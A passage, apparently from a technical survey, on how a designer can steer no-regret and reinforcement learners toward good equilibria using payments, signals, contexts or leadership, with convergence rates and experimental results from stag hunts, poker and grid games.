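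A designer can avoid this obstacle by using nonstationary policies, which can change from step to step. Working backwards from the last step then finds a coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. An algorithm called V-learning also lets policies depend on past play. As Garrido-Merchán explains, the amount of data it needs grows with the size of the largest individual action set instead of the number of joint actions, which is almost 10 million for ten agents with five actions each. However, these methods don't guarantee that the equilibrium they find is a good one.

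### Choosing the best equilibrium at every stage

In 2003, Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall introduced correlated-Q learning, an early attempt to do better. The agents learn the value of every joint action in each state, treat these values as a payoff table, and solve the linear program above. The utilitarian version maximises the sum of the agents' payoffs, and the egalitarian version maximises the smallest payoff to any agent. The method worked in small grid games, but it has no general guarantee of convergence. In 2005, Martin Zinkevich, Greenwald and Michael Littman showed that in some Markov games the action values are not enough to recover a stationary equilibrium.

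When a game's transition probabilities are known, designers can use PRISM-games, a verification tool by Marta Kwiatkowska and colleagues. It takes a model of the game and temporal-logic objectives, and computes equilibria with the highest total payoff by solving a small game in each state. A later extension can instead minimise the difference between the agents' payoffs. Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that earlier methods for welfare-maximising equilibria under temporal specifications all assumed known probabilities. HighNashSearch was meant to work without that assumption.

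Picking the best equilibrium at each stage, as in NVI, the baseline in the HighNashSearch experiments, can reduce total welfare. Suppose two hunters first decide whether to share the work of building a camp, then play the stag hunt. If both share the work, each gets 0.5. If neither does, each gets 0.2. If only one does, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 0.7. In the first stage, a hunter therefore always gets 0.2 more by not sharing the work, whatever the other does.

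A stage-by-stage method works backward from the last stage and selects Stag, worth 1 to each hunter, whatever happened at the camp. The hunters then have no reason to share, so each ends up with $0.2+1=1.2$. A better plan is to hunt stags if both shared and hares otherwise. Each hunter then earns $0.5+1=1.5$ by sharing and $0.7+0.75=1.45$ by shirking alone, so both share, and welfare is 3 instead of 2.4.

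The better plan relies on the milder kind of threat described earlier, a switch to a worse equilibrium after a deviation. One can still object that both hunters would rather forgive the deviation and hunt the stag.

### One zero-sum game for the whole problem

Zhang and colleagues avoid the stage-by-stage trap by optimising over the whole game at once. They use a *Lagrangian*, which replaces the constraint that nobody gains by disobeying with a penalty for each unit of such gains. Let μ be the designer's rule for giving recommendations, $d$ the strategies of obeying them, $x_i$ a possible deviation by agent $i$, and $u_0$ the designer's objective, such as social welfare. The problem becomes

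$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{x}\ \ u_0(\mu,d)-\lambda\sum_i\big[u_i(\mu,x_i,d_{-i})-u_i(\mu,d)\big].$$

This is a zero-sum game between the designer and an imaginary "deviator", who looks for each agent's most profitable way to disobey. Zhang and colleagues prove that once λ is large enough, the designer's optimal strategies are exactly the best equilibria.

In Chicken, the threshold for λ is 0.75. If the designer always recommends that both drivers swerve, welfare is 12, but each driver can gain 1 by going straight instead. With λ = 0.5, this recommendation scores $12-0.5\times2=11$, more than the best equilibrium's 10.5, so the penalty is too weak. With λ = 1, it scores 10, and the designer does better with the equilibrium.

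This matters in practice because researchers have spent years building fast methods for zero-sum games such as poker. Zhang and colleagues compared their approach with linear programming on 23 games, with a one-hour limit and a tolerance of 1% of the payoff range. The table below shows some of their results. In the *correlated* columns, the designer must keep the agents' information separate. In the *certification* columns, agents can withhold information from the designer but cannot misreport it.

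| Game | Nodes in game tree | Correlated: linear program | Correlated: learning | Certification: linear program | Certification: learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship | 1,420,639 | over 1 h | 10 min 48 s | over 1 h | 6 min 14 s |
| Sheriff | 712,552 | over 1 h | 3 min 34 s | over 1 h | 2 min 42 s |
| Leduc poker | 19,981 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 2 s | 0.2 s |
| Ridesharing | 6,238 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 1 s | 0.01 s |

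The times for learning are the best over several settings, which slightly favors learning. Even so, it was often more than ten times faster. The size of a game is a poor guide to its difficulty. Learning solved a Battleship game with 1.4 million nodes but failed on a ridesharing game with about 6,000. The ridesharing game took only a fraction of a second to solve once the designer could use the agents' information.

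Deep reinforcement learning struggles with the very large rewards that large values of λ produce. Zhang and colleagues therefore give a second version that fixes a welfare level τ and tests whether any equilibrium reaches it, which keeps all rewards between −2 and 2. Repeating the test with τ at the midpoint of the remaining range finds the best level to within a thousandth after ten rounds. They used this version with neural networks to design a four-round auction too large for exact methods. The auction raised about 1.1 in revenue, while no second-price auction they considered raised more than 1. The first version did not work with the same networks.

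### Computing the target while steering

OnlineSteer, the version of Zhang and colleagues' steering method that computes the target while steering, uses the real learners in place of the imaginary deviator. In each round, the designer gives recommendations, applies the payment scheme for games with many moves, and observes how the agents respond. If they find a profitable way to disobey, the designer's no-regret algorithm shifts away from the recommendations that allowed it, while still favouring those with high welfare.

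The drawback is slower convergence. For a known target and learners whose regret grows like $\sqrt T$, the payments and the distance from the target shrink like $T^{-1/4}$. With OnlineSteer, they shrink like $T^{-1/6}$, as does the shortfall from the best welfare. Halving these bounds therefore takes 64 times as many rounds, instead of 16 times. Convergence is slower partly because the designer does not know how large λ must be and has to use larger values as the number of rounds grows.

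OnlineSteer may also achieve higher welfare than a target computed beforehand when the designer does not know which deviations the agents can carry out. A precomputed target has to deter every conceivable deviation, whereas OnlineSteer approaches the best equilibrium given the deviations actually available to the agents.

### Does it have to be the best?

The hardness results describe worst cases, so how much they matter depends on the games that designers face. Conitzer and Sandholm note that some exponential-time methods for finding equilibria are often fast in practice. The problem is easy for two pricing algorithms on one platform if the platform can send recommendations, but not for a road network with thousands of vehicles, unless it has a helpful structure such as that of the aggregative games above. Nobody has surveyed deployed multi-agent systems to establish whether most of them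 pose easy or hard problems.

Finding the best equilibrium may not be necessary, since in some games all equilibria are reasonably good. Roughgarden identified a condition called *smoothness*, under which every coarse correlated equilibrium achieves a guaranteed fraction of the best possible welfare. For example, in routing games where delay grows linearly with traffic, the total travel time of no-regret drivers is on average at most 2.5 times the minimum. D'Andrea and Light extend this kind of guarantee, under a corresponding condition, to the weaker equilibria that common learning algorithms reach in Markov games. A designer in such a game might reasonably skip equilibrium selection.

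In other cases, accepting welfare τ instead of seeking the maximum saves some work, because the designer needs to solve only one of Zhang and colleagues' zero-sum games. But theorems by Austrin and colleagues and by Barman and Ligett indicate that a decent equilibrium can be as hard to find as the best one. The most useful evidence would be measurements of how far unassisted learners fall short of the best known equilibrium in games of realistic size. If they already achieve 95% of its welfare, steering them to a better equilibrium would add little welfare. In the three-action game from the first section, they achieve 40%, and even the second-best equilibrium would be a large improvement.

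## How much must the designer know and see?

A designer needs to know the agents' payoffs to compute the best equilibrium. The payment scheme for games with many moves also requires full feedback, meaning the designer sees each agent's whole strategy. The owner of a trading platform may have neither. The owner sees the trades that agents make but not the ones they would have made at other prices, and can only guess what each trade is worth to them.

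### Seeing only what happens

In a game with a single move, the designer has nothing to observe beyond the agents' actions. In a longer game, the designer may see only the moves that were played, and not what the agents would have done in situations that never arose. This is called *trajectory feedback*. Zhang and colleagues prove that under trajectory feedback, no fixed cap on the payment per round is enough to steer the agents in every game, even if total payments may keep growing.

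Their counterexample is a stag hunt with $n$ hunters, who choose Stag or Hare without knowing which of two situations they are in. With probability $n/(n+1)$, one randomly chosen hunter acts alone, getting 0.5 for Hare and 0 for Stag, while the others get 0. With probability $1/(n+1)$, the hunters hunt as a group and act in turn, starting with a randomly chosen hunter. Each gets 1 if all play Stag, but the hunt ends with 0 for everyone as soon as one plays Hare. Everyone playing Stag is an equilibrium that gives each hunter $1/(n+1)$ on average. Everyone playing Hare is also an equilibrium, but it gives each hunter half as much.

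Suppose all the hunters play Hare, and the designer wants to make Stag worthwhile for one of them. Switching costs that hunter 0.5 whenever it acts alone. The designer can reward the switch on two kinds of occasion:

- *The hunter acts alone and plays Stag.* A payment of 0.5 would cover the loss. But this happens just as often when everyone plays Stag, so the designer would have to keep paying forever.
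- *The hunter goes first in a group hunt, plays Stag, and the next hunter plays Hare.* This never happens once everyone plays Stag, so the promise eventually costs nothing. But while the others play Hare, the hunter goes first in a group hunt only once in $n(n+1)$ rounds. The promise must therefore be at least $n/2$.

With 32 hunters, the promise must be at least 16, so a cap of 8 is too low. A designer with full feedback would not have this problem, because they would see the other hunters' plans to play Hare in every round.

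Steering becomes possible again if the cap can grow with the number of rounds. *TrajectorySteer*, the scheme from Zhang and colleagues' simulated games, pays every agent a small bonus α if they all followed the target, and otherwise pays $P$ to those that did. The target is an equilibrium, so an agent can gain by leaving it only if others have left too. $P$ rewards the agent for staying when the designer observes that others have left, and must be large because the designer may rarely observe this.

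For learners whose regret grows like $\sqrt T$, Zhang and colleagues let $P$ grow like $T^{1/8}$ and shrink the bonus α like $T^{-1/8}$. The distance between actual play and the target then falls like $T^{-1/4}$, but the average payment falls only like $T^{-1/8}$. (The paper's introduction gives the slower rate for both, but the theorem proves the faster one for play.) Halving the bound on the distance takes $2^4=16$ times as many rounds, the same as under full feedback, while halving the bound on the average payment takes $2^8=256$ times as many. In these bounds, a designer who sees less pays more, but play approaches the target at the same rate.

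The bounds are far too weak to plan with. In a game with 16 possible endings and regret of $\sqrt T$, the payment bound reaches 0.1 only after about $10^{20}$ rounds, when $P$ is 2,560 times the largest payoff. In the simulated games, a small constant $P$ was usually enough. A constant $P$ can fail, as it did in the 32-hunter game, but that game's design makes the useful occasions unusually rare.

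### Learning payoffs by paying

In games with a single move, the flat promise described earlier steers agents to a given equilibrium even if the designer does not know their payoffs. The designer still needs the payoffs to find out which outcomes are equilibria.

The designer may not be able to measure a hunter's preference for Hare by raising the payment for Stag until the hunter switches, because no-regret learners respond to their whole history and not just to the current offer. A learner that has so far done better than any fixed action would have has negative regret. It can then play badly for a long time and still satisfy the no-regret condition, so the designer learns nothing from its behaviour in those rounds.

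Zhang, Lin, Chen and Sandholm solve this problem in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* by turning the measurement into a zero-sum game. For a single agent with $m$ actions and payoffs $u$, the designer chooses a payment between 0 and 2 for each action, with the payments adding up to $m$, and tries to minimise what the agent earns in total:

$$\min_{p}\ \max_{x}\ \sum_{a} x(a)\,\big[u(a)+p(a)\big].$$

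Here $x(a)$ is the probability that the agent plays action $a$. If one action had a higher total of payoff and payment than the others, the agent would choose it, so the designer does best by making all the totals equal. This means offering higher payments for actions that earn less by themselves.

The designer can find these payments with a simple rule. It starts by paying 1 for every action. After each round, it slightly lowers the payment for the action the agent played and raises the others to keep the sum constant. For example, suppose a hunter's partner always plays Hare, so that Stag earns the hunter 0 and Hare earns 0.75. The average payments approach 1.375 for Stag and 0.625 for Hare, which bring both totals to 1.375. The payments then differ by 0.75, as do the payoffs. The rule uses only the agent's actions, and it works with any no-regret learner because the average play of two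 no-regret learners in a zero-sum game approaches its equilibrium.

With several agents, the designer measures one agent's payoffs while holding the others' actions fixed. Each of the others receives 2 for playing its assigned action, which makes that action better than any alternative by at least 1. The designer privately signals to each agent either which action to play or that it is the one under study. The agents must have low regret on each signal separately. Otherwise, an agent could build up negative regret while others are under study and use it to offset positive regret when its own turn comes.

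To learn all payoff differences to within ε, this method needs a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ and polynomial in $M$, the number of joint actions. No method can avoid this dependence on ε. The number of rounds must also grow roughly in proportion to $M$, because the designer sees only one joint action per round. The total payment needed is proportional to the number of rounds.

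With the estimated payoffs, the designer can compute a target and steer the agents to it, adding a margin to the payments to cover estimation errors. The target may include permanent payments if the designer values the outcome more than the payments. The designer's average result, after payments, comes within a multiple of $T^{-1/4}$ of the best possible. Against some no-regret learners, even a designer who knew every payoff from the start could do no better in the long run. In games with a single move, a designer who doesn't know the payoffs therefore needs more time but can do as well in the long run.

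### What behaviour cannot reveal

Payments can reveal only the differences between an agent's own actions. This is a serious limit for a designer who wants high social welfare. Consider a hunter with these payoffs:

| | Other plays Stag | Other plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 0.25 | 0 |
| Hare | 0 | 0.75 |

The table differs from the original stag hunt only in that a hunter earns 0.75 less whenever its partner plays Stag. Stag still earns 0.25 more than Hare against a partner who plays Stag, and Hare still earns 0.75 more than Stag against a partner who plays Hare, so a learner that responds only to these differences reacts to every payment as before. But both hunters are now better off when they both play Hare than when they both play Stag. A designer who had learned everything possible from the hunters' behaviour would still not know which equilibrium to steer them toward.

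*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* avoids the problem by giving the designer a known objective defined over joint actions. When the designer's objective is the agents' welfare, the designer must get the missing information some other way, and specifications can supply it. If the designer has each agent's formula, the designer can tell from the course of play whether the agent succeeded, without inferring anything from the agent's choices.

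### Fresh contexts and a faster search

Yorulmaz and Başar make the simple search usable again in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* by making a stronger assumption about the agents. Before each round, the designer shows every agent a label, called a *context*. The agents keep a separate learning state for each context, so they start afresh in a new one and resume where they left off when an old one returns. The designer can therefore use a new context to run a test that the agents' earlier learning doesn't distort.

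Suppose the designer wants to know how much a hunter loses by playing Stag against Hare. The loss is 0.75, but at first the designer knows only that it lies between 0 and 1. The designer tests payments of 0.25 and 0.75 for Stag, each in a new context, while paying the partner to stay on Hare. If the hunter chooses Stag in at least three quarters of the rounds, the payment was high enough, or very nearly. If the hunter chooses Stag in at most a quarter of the rounds, the payment was too low, or very nearly.

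A result in between is inconclusive, which happens only when the payment is close to the true value. Here, a payment of 0.75 makes the hunter indifferent, so that test may be inconclusive. The test at 0.25 is conclusive and shows the designer that the true value is at least about 0.2. The two payments are far enough apart that at least one test is always conclusive. Each pair of tests shrinks the remaining range by at least a tenth, and the designer repeats them until the range is narrow enough.

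For $n$ agents with at most $m$ actions each, the bounds on the number of rounds are of the following order.

| Method | General bound | Two agents, two actions each |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum game (2025) | $(nm^3M^5+m^2M^4n^4)/\varepsilon^2$ | $32{,}768/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Search with fresh contexts (2026) | $Mn^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $32/\varepsilon^2$ |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they are not estimates of how long either method takes. In the stag hunt, the first test alone lasts 9,216 rounds, even if the constant in the learners' regret bound is only 1. The 2025 paper did not try to find the best dependence on $M$, so part of the improvement may come from a tighter analysis. The new method scales much better with the number of joint actions, but it needs many more contexts than the earlier method, which used one signal per action and one extra.

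Yorulmaz and Başar extend the search to games with many moves, where the designer sees only the course of play. They estimate how much each action is worth at each point where an agent might choose it, given a plan for everyone's behaviour elsewhere, rather than the payoff at every ending. Points that play seldom reaches take many rounds to learn about. If play reaches a point once in 1,000 rounds, any method needs on the order of 1,000 rounds, and the bound for their method grows with the square of that number. The method also tests every combination of complete plans, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

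### Learning, computing and steering together

Zhang and colleagues had left open whether a designer with trajectory feedback could find the best equilibrium of a game with many moves while steering agents towards it. OnlineSteer, their method for doing both at once, needs full feedback in such games. Yorulmaz and Başar's algorithm, *Learn-Compute-Steer*, does it with trajectory feedback and without knowing the agents' payoffs. It combines three tasks:

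1. *Learn.* In about $T^{3/4}$ of the $T$ rounds, the designer runs payment tests. In a million rounds, that is about 32,000, or 3%. Once a full set of estimates is ready, the designer starts on another with half the error.
2. *Compute.* In every round, the designer updates a distribution over recommendations using the latest estimates. A penalty on profitable disobedience moves the distribution towards the best equilibrium.
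3. *Steer.* In all other rounds, the designer sends recommendations drawn from the running average of these distributions and pays according to TrajectorySteer. These rounds all share one context.

With high probability, the distance between actual play and the play the designer asked for and the shortfall from the best equilibrium both fall like $T^{-1/4}$. Average payments fall like $T^{-1/8}$. These rates omit logarithmic factors. OnlineSteer's corresponding bounds all fall like $T^{-1/6}$, so the new algorithm has a faster rate for play but a slower one for payments. It also relies on separate learning states and on promised payments that grow with $T$. For two agents and a million rounds, the designer must be able to pay about 90 times the largest payoff in a single round.

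Yorulmaz and Başar tested the algorithm on a stag hunt in which joint Stag earns 1 each, joint Hare 0.6 each, a lone hare hunter 0.7 and a lone stag hunter 0. Hare is risk-dominant here too. The agents learned with CFR+ and, in 20 runs, began to follow recommendations after only a few updates. The recommendations improved more slowly. They were close to uniform at first, so agents from ten different starting points all moved towards playing Stag half the time. As the designer's computation progressed, the agents moved together towards Stag. The designer knew its objective, the agents' average payoff, from the start, but the algorithm had to learn the individual incentives.

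In ten runs of two-player Kuhn poker, the shortfall, the payments and the distance from the recommended play all decreased after an initial phase. The plots cover only the steering rounds, so they leave out the cost of the payment tests. Kuhn poker is zero-sum, so each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. The experiment therefore tests whether the algorithm works in a game with several moves, but not whether it can steer agents out of a bad equilibrium.

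### When the learning rule is unknown

All these guarantees assume vanishing regret. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can be unrealistic, because keeping regret low usually requires careful processing of the whole history, while people rely heavily on recent experience. The paper studies *Markovian* agents, whose next policy depends only on their current policy and current rewards. The gradient learners in the stag hunt are an example. The designer knows the game and sees the agents' policies, but knows only that their learning rule is on a finite list. The designer gets one attempt of fixed length and cannot reset the agents, but can practise on simulations of every rule on the list.

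Huang and colleagues prove that when agents learn by natural policy gradient, a common learning rule, large enough payments over enough rounds can bring them as close as desired to the best outcome. This holds from any starting point at which every action has some probability. A designer who doesn't know the agents' learning rule can still steer them if there is time to identify the rule first and then steer. When some payment always makes the candidate rules produce noticeably different behaviour, the time needed to identify the right one grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

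They tested this on a stag hunt with two possible rules, a slow one with an average learning rate of 0.7 and a fast one with an average of 1. They built one strategy for each rule and a third that used the probability of each rule given the agents' behaviour so far. A strategy succeeded if the agents were within 0.01 of the best outcome after 500 steps.

| Designer's strategy | Slow learners: success | Slow learners: cost | Fast learners: success | Fast learners: cost |
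|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Built for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Based on current probabilities | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

A designer who wrongly assumes that the agents learn quickly pays too little and usually fails to steer them. Steering still succeeds if the designer wrongly assumes that they learn slowly, but the payments are almost 50% higher than necessary. Keeping track of both possibilities avoids most of the failures and most of the overpayment.

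This tracking becomes impractical with a long list of rules, so Huang and colleagues split the attempt into an exploration phase and a steering phase. In their test, ten agents had to choose the same action. Some learned more slowly when payments rose above a threshold, which could prolong the payments. Each agent could be one of three types, giving 59,049 combinations. Small payments could not distinguish the types, because all agents behaved alike below the threshold. Payments chosen to expose the differences identified the types almost perfectly within 30 steps, while random payments took more than 300.

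Huang and colleagues also steered agents controlled by neural networks in a grid version of the stag hunt. The designer saw only the agents' recent moves but still got them to switch from hunting hares to hunting the stag. However, the designer had trained the steering strategy on agents with the same learning rule. None of the experiments tested what happens if the true rule is missing from the list.

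### Large populations in an unknown environment

Widmer, Huang and He (2025), in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, consider a designer who does not know how the environment responds to actions. They use *mean-field games*, in which very many interchangeable agents each respond to the overall distribution of the population. Each round, the designer sees this distribution, along with the path and noisy rewards of one randomly chosen agent. The designer knows the objective, such as an even spread of vehicles over a road network, but not which distributions are achievable.

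The designer can still steer the population towards a given policy. In each state, the scheme compares the share of agents taking each action with the share that the policy prescribes, and pays more for actions that too few agents take. The designer does not need to know where the actions lead.

The designer keeps a set of environment models that fit the data and picks the target policy that would do best under the most favourable of them. The outcome is good if that model is right, and otherwise the population's behaviour produces data that help rule it out. The designer changes the target policy only after the number of observations of some action in some state has doubled, so the number of changes grows logarithmically with $T$.

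When the target changes, ordinary no-regret learners could ignore the new one, because negative regret from an earlier phase can offset the regret this causes. Widmer and colleagues therefore assume that regret is low over every stretch of rounds, which is called *no adaptive regret*. Simple algorithms such as online gradient descent satisfy this condition. The other methods use signals and contexts to solve the same problem.

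If adaptive regret grows like $\sqrt T$, the average shortfall from the best outcome falls roughly like $T^{-1/4}$. Average payments fall at the same rate if the agents have no rewards of their own. If they do, the designer estimates those rewards and pays enough to cancel the differences in reward between actions. Only the average payment above that amount falls to zero.

The cancelling payment raises the reward for every action to the highest possible, so it can be large. If agents could earn at most 1 and the target pays them 0.6, the designer pays about 0.4 per agent in every round, even when the target is already an equilibrium and promises alone could sustain it. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper schemes may exist, but they chose this one because it works for any target, including those that are not equilibria. Their model also requires that an agent's next state not depend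 on how many others are nearby, although its reward may.

### Steering without payments

A designer who cannot pay may still be able to join the game as a player. In the stag hunt, a designer who always plays Stag makes Stag worth 0.25 more than Hare to the other hunter. If that hunter is a no-regret learner with regret of at most $\sqrt T$, it plays Hare in at most $4\sqrt T$ rounds, or 4,000 out of a million. The designer earns nothing in those rounds and 1 in all the others. This works because there is only one other hunter, whereas in the group hunt with 32 hunters, a single hunter who always plays Stag would change nothing.

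In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, a leader commits to a strategy after considering how the other player will best respond. Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan proved in 2019 that a leader who knows a no-regret learner's payoffs can, under mild conditions, earn almost as much as in this equilibrium.

The result may be good for the leader but poor for the group. In the game of Chicken from the previous section, the leader does best by committing to keep going. The learner then swerves, so the leader gets 7 and the learner gets 2. Their total payoff is 9, compared with 10.5 in the best correlated equilibrium.

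If the leader does not know the learner's payoffs, the guarantee no longer holds. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever algorithm the leader uses, there is a no-regret learner against which it earns less than the Stackelberg payoff, by a constant amount per round, in one of the two games. This happens even if the leader knows the game is one of these two, because it cannot learn accurately enough which one it is playing.

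*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* points out that payments remove this obstacle. With payments, the designer can directly change the payoff gap between any two of the learner's actions, whereas a leader can use only the gaps that its own actions create.

*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) seems to conflict with this impossibility. It showed that a leader can discover its best commitment through repeated play against a no-regret learner, though possibly only after exponentially many rounds. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar interpret this result as applying to learners with no adaptive regret, who cannot use past success to hide their preferences. Their own theorem allows any learner whose regret is low over the whole game.

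How quickly a leader can learn also depends on the type of learner it faces. Brown and colleagues describe a game in which the leader needs only polynomially many rounds in the number of actions if the learner has low regret against every rule for swapping its actions. The leader needs exponentially many rounds if the learner is *mean-based*, meaning that it mostly plays whatever has earned the most on average so far.

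Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar also find that it is enough for the leader to estimate the learner's payoffs reasonably well in a vanishing share of the rounds. The leader then commits to a strategy with a safety margin, so that the desired response is clearly best for the learner despite estimation errors. They prove that this works in two cases. In the first, the learner has two actions and its payoff rises with every update. In the second, the learner uses stochastic mirror ascent, a family of gradient-based methods, and the leader knows the step sizes and the exact variant.

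### Which cases remain open

The table lists the main guarantees for learners with regret of order $\sqrt T$, leaving out constants and logarithms. The row for Markovian agents does not involve regret.

| Setting | Designer knows | Designer sees | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, many moves | Payoffs | Whole strategies | Play and payments improve like $T^{-1/4}$ with a fixed cap |
| Payments, many moves | Payoffs | Course of play | Play improves like $T^{-1/4}$ and payments like $T^{-1/8}$; the cap must grow |
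| Payments and signals, one move | Own objective | Actions | Result after payments approaches the best possible like $T^{-1/4}$ |
| Payments and contexts, many moves | Own objective, rules of the game | Course of play | Play improves like $T^{-1/4}$ and payments like $T^{-1/8}$; the cap must grow |
| Payments, Markovian agents | Payoffs, list of learning rules | Policies | Final play close to the best outcome, given enough time and money to identify the rule and steer |
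| Payments, large population | Own objective, possible reward functions | Population distribution, one agent's path | Outcome improves like $T^{-1/4}$; payments may never vanish |
| Leader's own actions | Both players' payoffs | Actions | Almost the Stackelberg payoff |
| Leader's own actions | Own payoffs | Actions | None that covers every no-regret learner |

The most important open question is whether designers can do without separate learning for each signal or context. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* asks whether payments alone can reveal the payoffs of several agents. A method that worked for ordinary no-regret learners would settle this, and so would a proof that these learners can always hide their payoffs, as they can from a leader who cannot pay. The paper also asks whether a designer can steer without learning the whole game. The flat promise shows that this is possible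 when the designer already knows a good equilibrium, so the hard part is finding one.

It is also unclear whether average payments must fall as slowly as $T^{-1/8}$ when the designer sees only the course of play. A matching lower bound would show that limited observation makes this slow rate unavoidable, while a scheme with a faster rate would show that TrajectorySteer uses larger payments than necessary.

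For robots with task specifications, the largest gap is that Yorulmaz and Başar's method does not yet cover Markov games. A fixed-length episode can in principle be written as a tree, but with four joint actions at each of ten steps, even a deterministic game has about a million possible sequences of play, and the payment bound for TrajectorySteer grows with the square root of that number.

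## Do real learners behave as the guarantees assume?

Steering works when agents' regret vanishes, and equilibrium design works when agents play a Nash equilibrium. An agent can learn for a long time without meeting either condition, so the value of both approaches depends on how trained agents behave in practice.

### Eight games with temporal goals

Adalat and colleagues trained agents on eight games in which each agent had its own temporal-logic formula and a threshold, such as succeeding in at least 80% of episodes. The agents learned from reward machines built from these formulas.

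In four of the games, a guard faces one or two intruders on a slippery grid. The guard must keep them from a goal in two of these games and catch one in the other two. In the remaining games, players must collect a coin of their own colour before one of the other colour, hunt stags together, pick apples without being zapped by a rival, or be the first to claim territory.

All the learners except Nash-Q were independent. Each agent ran Q-learning or PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and in some versions it also predicted how the others would respond to each of its actions. Nash-Q resembles correlated-Q learning but computes a Nash equilibrium in each state. It finished within the 96-hour limit only on the stag hunt.

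Adalat and colleagues trained each learner with five random seeds and tested the resulting policies on 1,000 new episodes per seed. They then looked for profitable deviations by training each agent further while holding the others' policies fixed. For each game, the table shows the learner that gave some agent the highest success rate. The last column adds up the improvements that the further training found for all agents.

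| Game | Learner | Most successful agent | Least successful agent | Agents certain to meet threshold in all runs | Total gain found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding a goal, one intruder | PPO with predictions | 0.979 | 0.020 | 1 of 2 | 0.000 |
| Catching, one intruder | PPO with predictions | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1 of 2 | 0.000 |
| Guarding a goal, two intruders | Q-learning with predictions | 0.975 | 0.011 | 2 of 3 | 0.008 |
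| Catching, two intruders | Q-learning | 0.969 | 0.030 | 2 of 3 | 0.002 |
| Coins | PPO | 0.507 | 0.503 | 2 of 2 | 0.044 |
| Stag hunt | Nash-Q | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2 of 2 | 0.000 |
| Commons Harvest (apples) | Q-learning | 0.817 | 0.001 | 0 of 4 | 0.206 |
| Territory | Q-learning | 0.923 | 0.054 | 1 of 2 | 0.031 |

("Certain" here means with 95% statistical confidence for all agents together.)

Most of these policies look like equilibria, but a low gain may only mean that the search was too weak to find a profitable deviation. In the catching game with one intruder, the guard never succeeded and the search found no improvement. Yet Adalat and colleagues calculated that a guard playing optimally can catch even the best intruder about 13% of the time. The search therefore missed a better strategy, worth at least 0.13 to the guard.

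The coin game's success rate of one half raises a similar doubt, because a player could get roughly that by picking up the first coin it came across, if both colours are equally common. A player that avoided the wrong colour should do much better, yet the search found a total gain of only 0.044.

The gain of 0.206 in Commons Harvest is also uncertain. It is the sum for four agents, so the average is about 0.05 per agent, which is the study's tolerance for a single agent. The search tested each deviation on only 32 episodes and counted every apparent loss as zero, so chance alone tends to push the total up. But a better search might find larger gains. Adalat and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cannot certify an equilibrium.

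### What the stag hunt result means

In the stag hunt, the study's clearest success, both agents met their goal in every test episode. Each episode lasts 20 rounds, and the basic payoffs are four times those in the running example. The agents learned from a formula rather than from these payoffs. The formula requires them to hunt stags together twice in a row and then make matching choices for the rest of the episode.

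This formula removes the risk that usually drives learners to Hare. A hunter who tries Stag alone early in the episode loses nothing, because the pair can still succeed later. Hunting hares forever remains an equilibrium, with a success rate of zero, but no hunter has a reason to prefer it. Nash-Q also helps, because the version used here picks the equilibrium with the highest total value whenever it finds several. The result therefore shows that a designer can reach Stag by rewriting the agents' goals and selecting the equilibrium centrally, but not that independent learners escape Hare when they are rewarded for the hares and stags they catch.

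Adalat and colleagues prove that Nash-Q converges to an equilibrium if small errors in the estimated values don't cause large changes in the payoffs of the selected equilibrium. The stag hunt satisfies this condition because joint Stag has a clearly higher total payoff than joint Hare. The two-provider game violates it because a tiny error can switch the selection between its two splits, which give the agents 6 and 4 or 4 and 6, and so change each agent's payoff by 2.

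### Why an equilibrium can miss every threshold

An equilibrium only ensures that no agent can do better by changing its own strategy alone, so an agent may still fall well below its threshold. In the catching game with one intruder, the designer set the guard's threshold at a 30% success rate. The intruder can limit the guard to 13%, so no equilibrium meets that threshold, and an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.05 gives the guard at most 18%. More training cannot fix this, so the designer has to lower the threshold or change the game.

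A method may also fail to select a suitable equilibrium even when one exists. Suppose two agents each need to succeed at least half the time. One equilibrium gives them success rates of 0.95 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.55 each. A method that maximises the total picks the first, because 1.15 exceeds 1.10, even though the second agent then misses its target.

The four apple harvesters had thresholds of 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, and their average success rates were 0.817, 0.608, 0.001 and 0.005. The first two agents each met their thresholds with confidence in three of the five runs, and the other two never did. Adalat and colleagues therefore recommend testing each threshold directly on fresh episodes after training. Testing on 1,000 episodes estimates a single agent's success rate to within about 0.043, with 95% confidence.

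### Rewards that describe a different game

The same study compared the automata with rewards written by hand in Python, which were meant to express the same goals but gave the games different equilibria. For example, the intruder who must reach a goal without colliding gets a hand-written reward of 1 for arriving and −1 for a collision. Suppose it has a route on which it arrives safely 40% of the time, and otherwise collides once and never arrives. The expected reward is $0.4-0.6=-0.2$, so the intruder does better by staying put. Under the formula, the route is worth 0.4 and staying put is worth 0, so it does better by taking the route.

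In the coin game, the hand-written reward counts every coin, whereas whether the formula is satisfied depends only on the first. A player that takes a coin of the wrong colour first therefore fails its task but can still earn a high reward. An equilibrium for either reward may not be an equilibrium for the formula.

Discounting can cause a similar mismatch, as in the gate example. Adalat and colleagues trained the pursuit agents with a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of up to 100 steps, so success at the last step was worth only $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$ times as much as immediate success. Discounting shrinks the measured gains even in games of fixed length. With the same discount factor and 100 steps, a discounted gain of 0.05 means the chance of success rose by about 0.14. Adalat and colleagues avoided this error by measuring gains without discounting, although the agents searched for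 deviations using their discounted rewards.

### Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

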